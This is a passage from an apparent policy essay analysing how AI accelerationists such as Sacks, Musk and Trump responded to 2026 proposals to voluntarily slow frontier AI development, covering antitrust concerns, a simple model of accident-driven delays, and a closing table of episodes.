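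By September some laboratory leaders wanted to slow down. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes him as hoping that voluntary slowdowns would become common until the laboratories shared a set of safety standards. On 12 September Amodei published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", which Sam Altman and Musk backed.

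Musk's support is surprising because in May he had lobbied against a voluntary testing scheme that would have caused much less delay. The break-in at Hugging Face may have changed his mind. He may also have thought that his company, which trailed Anthropic and OpenAI, would catch up if everyone slowed down. Or he may object more to government testing than to delay.

Sacks took a position close to this last one in September, when he said that AI companies could slow down voluntarily but opposed both an approval regime and an exemption from antitrust law. Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to limit output, because such agreements can raise prices. A laboratory can decide on its own to train its next model more slowly, but if it agrees with its rivals that they will all do so, a court might find that they have formed a cartel.

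Without an exemption, companies would mostly have to slow down separately. If two laboratories would each prefer that both spend an extra six months on safety, but each would lose its customers by waiting alone, both will rush. Sacks therefore accepts slowdowns in principle but rejects two of the main ways to bring them about. His worry about the exemption is reasonable, because companies that meet to discuss safety could also agree to keep out new competitors.

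Even this limited permission is incompatible with the claim that any deceleration of AI is murder. If that claim were true, a company that slowed down voluntarily would also be committing murder, and Sacks should not allow it. He could use the philosophers' distinction to argue that a company that holds back its own AI only lets people die, while a government that stops the company kills them. But the reasons he gave in May and August were about licensing, competition with China and regulatory capture, so he needs that argument less than Andreessen does.

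### Slowing down to go faster

Some accelerationists might support a slowdown for the reason Venkatesh Rao gives, that AI would get further sooner. Suppose a laboratory working as fast as it can makes 10 units of progress a year, but has a serious accident after every two years of work and has to shut down for a year. It would make 20 units every three years, or about 6.7 a year. If it slowed to 8 units a year and had an accident only after every ten years of work, it would make 80 units every 11 years, or about 7.3 a year.

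Events in the summer of 2026 give this argument some support. Anthropic released Fable with a flaw that the government considered dangerous, and within days it had to switch the model off. Another week of tests might have avoided this, though Anthropic denied that the flaw was serious. Nuclear power, Andreessen's favourite warning about regulation, may also be an example. The accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl turned many people against reactors, and a more careful industry might have built more of them.

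The argument for pacing would fail if accidents were rare at full speed or if pacing did little to prevent them, because the faster laboratory would then win. It could also fail if a rival country raced ahead during the slowdown, or if officials kept tightening the limits after the danger had passed. An accelerationist has to look at the evidence for each of these and can't reject pacing just because it means going slower.

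Rao's argument may also appeal to people who consider acceleration sacred, because he tells them they can have more of what they already want. Adding money to a peace deal made the most uncompromising Israeli settlers angrier, but Rao doesn't ask accelerationists to make a taboo trade-off by giving up speed for money or even safety. They may not believe him, but they have no reason to find the offer insulting.

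He didn't persuade Huang or Trump, who both refused to support a slowdown. On 15 September, Fortune reported that Trump was resisting calls for one even as talk of AI's existential risks went mainstream. Huang's refusal is weak evidence that he opposes a slowdown on principle, because Nvidia has an obvious interest in laboratories training new models as fast as they can. Trump's refusal is more puzzling, since his own administration had taken Fable off the market three months earlier.

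### Slowness and state power

Trump's position makes sense if he objects to slowness but not to state power. He was willing to let officials hold back a particular model but didn't want America as a whole to fall behind China. Sacks's position in September was nearly the reverse. He could tolerate companies slowing down but didn't want the state to decide when they should. People call both men accelerationists, yet a compromise that satisfied one might be unacceptable to the other.

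The distinction also explains how Ball could attack the controls in June and sign the letter in July. He objected to officials who improvised the rules and wanted a plan with known rules, whereas someone who objected to any slowdown would have rejected both the controls and the letter.

But the two objections are hard to separate completely. A company that slows down voluntarily will probably speed up again once it starts losing customers, while a government office may keep its powers for decades. Someone who counted only lives lost to delay could worry much more about a licensing office than about a voluntary pause, even if the pause caused more delay at first. Sacks's fear in May that a later administration would make voluntary tests compulsory is partly a fear of this kind.

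Offering a rule that expires would be one way to find out what someone objects to. Suppose Congress let officials hold back the most capable models for up to 60 days, under a law that lapsed after two years unless Congress passed it again. Someone who mainly feared endless delay should find this much less objectionable than a permanent licence, but someone who thought officials should never have such power would still oppose it, probably even if the limit were a single day.

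Amodei published the second part of "We Must Pace the Frontier" on 30 November. Accelerationists had less than a week to answer it by early December, so any lack of response by then would mean little. The table compares the responses in each episode with the three readings of the murder claim.

| Episode | Who slowed AI, or wanted to | Response | Reading it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| May: order on testing models | Trump's officials | Sacks, Musk and Zuckerberg lobbied against it. Sacks later praised an order that ruled out licensing. | Heavy cost, since Sacks accepted tests on some terms |
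| June: controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 | The Trump administration | Sacks defended the first order, then warned against restricting models. Andreessen took no clear side. | Heavy cost for Sacks; for Andreessen, language to rally or intimidate |
| July: "Pacing the Frontier" | Laboratory employees, who asked only for the means to do it | Critics warned about regulatory capture, China and a global gatekeeper. | None of the three; they mostly objected to who would have control |
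| 12 September: "We Must Pace the Frontier" | Amodei, with support from Altman and Musk | Sacks accepted voluntary slowdowns but no antitrust exemption or approval regime. Huang and Trump refused. | Heavy cost for Sacks; the refusals alone don't favour any reading |
| 30 November: the second part | Amodei | Too recent to judge | None yet |
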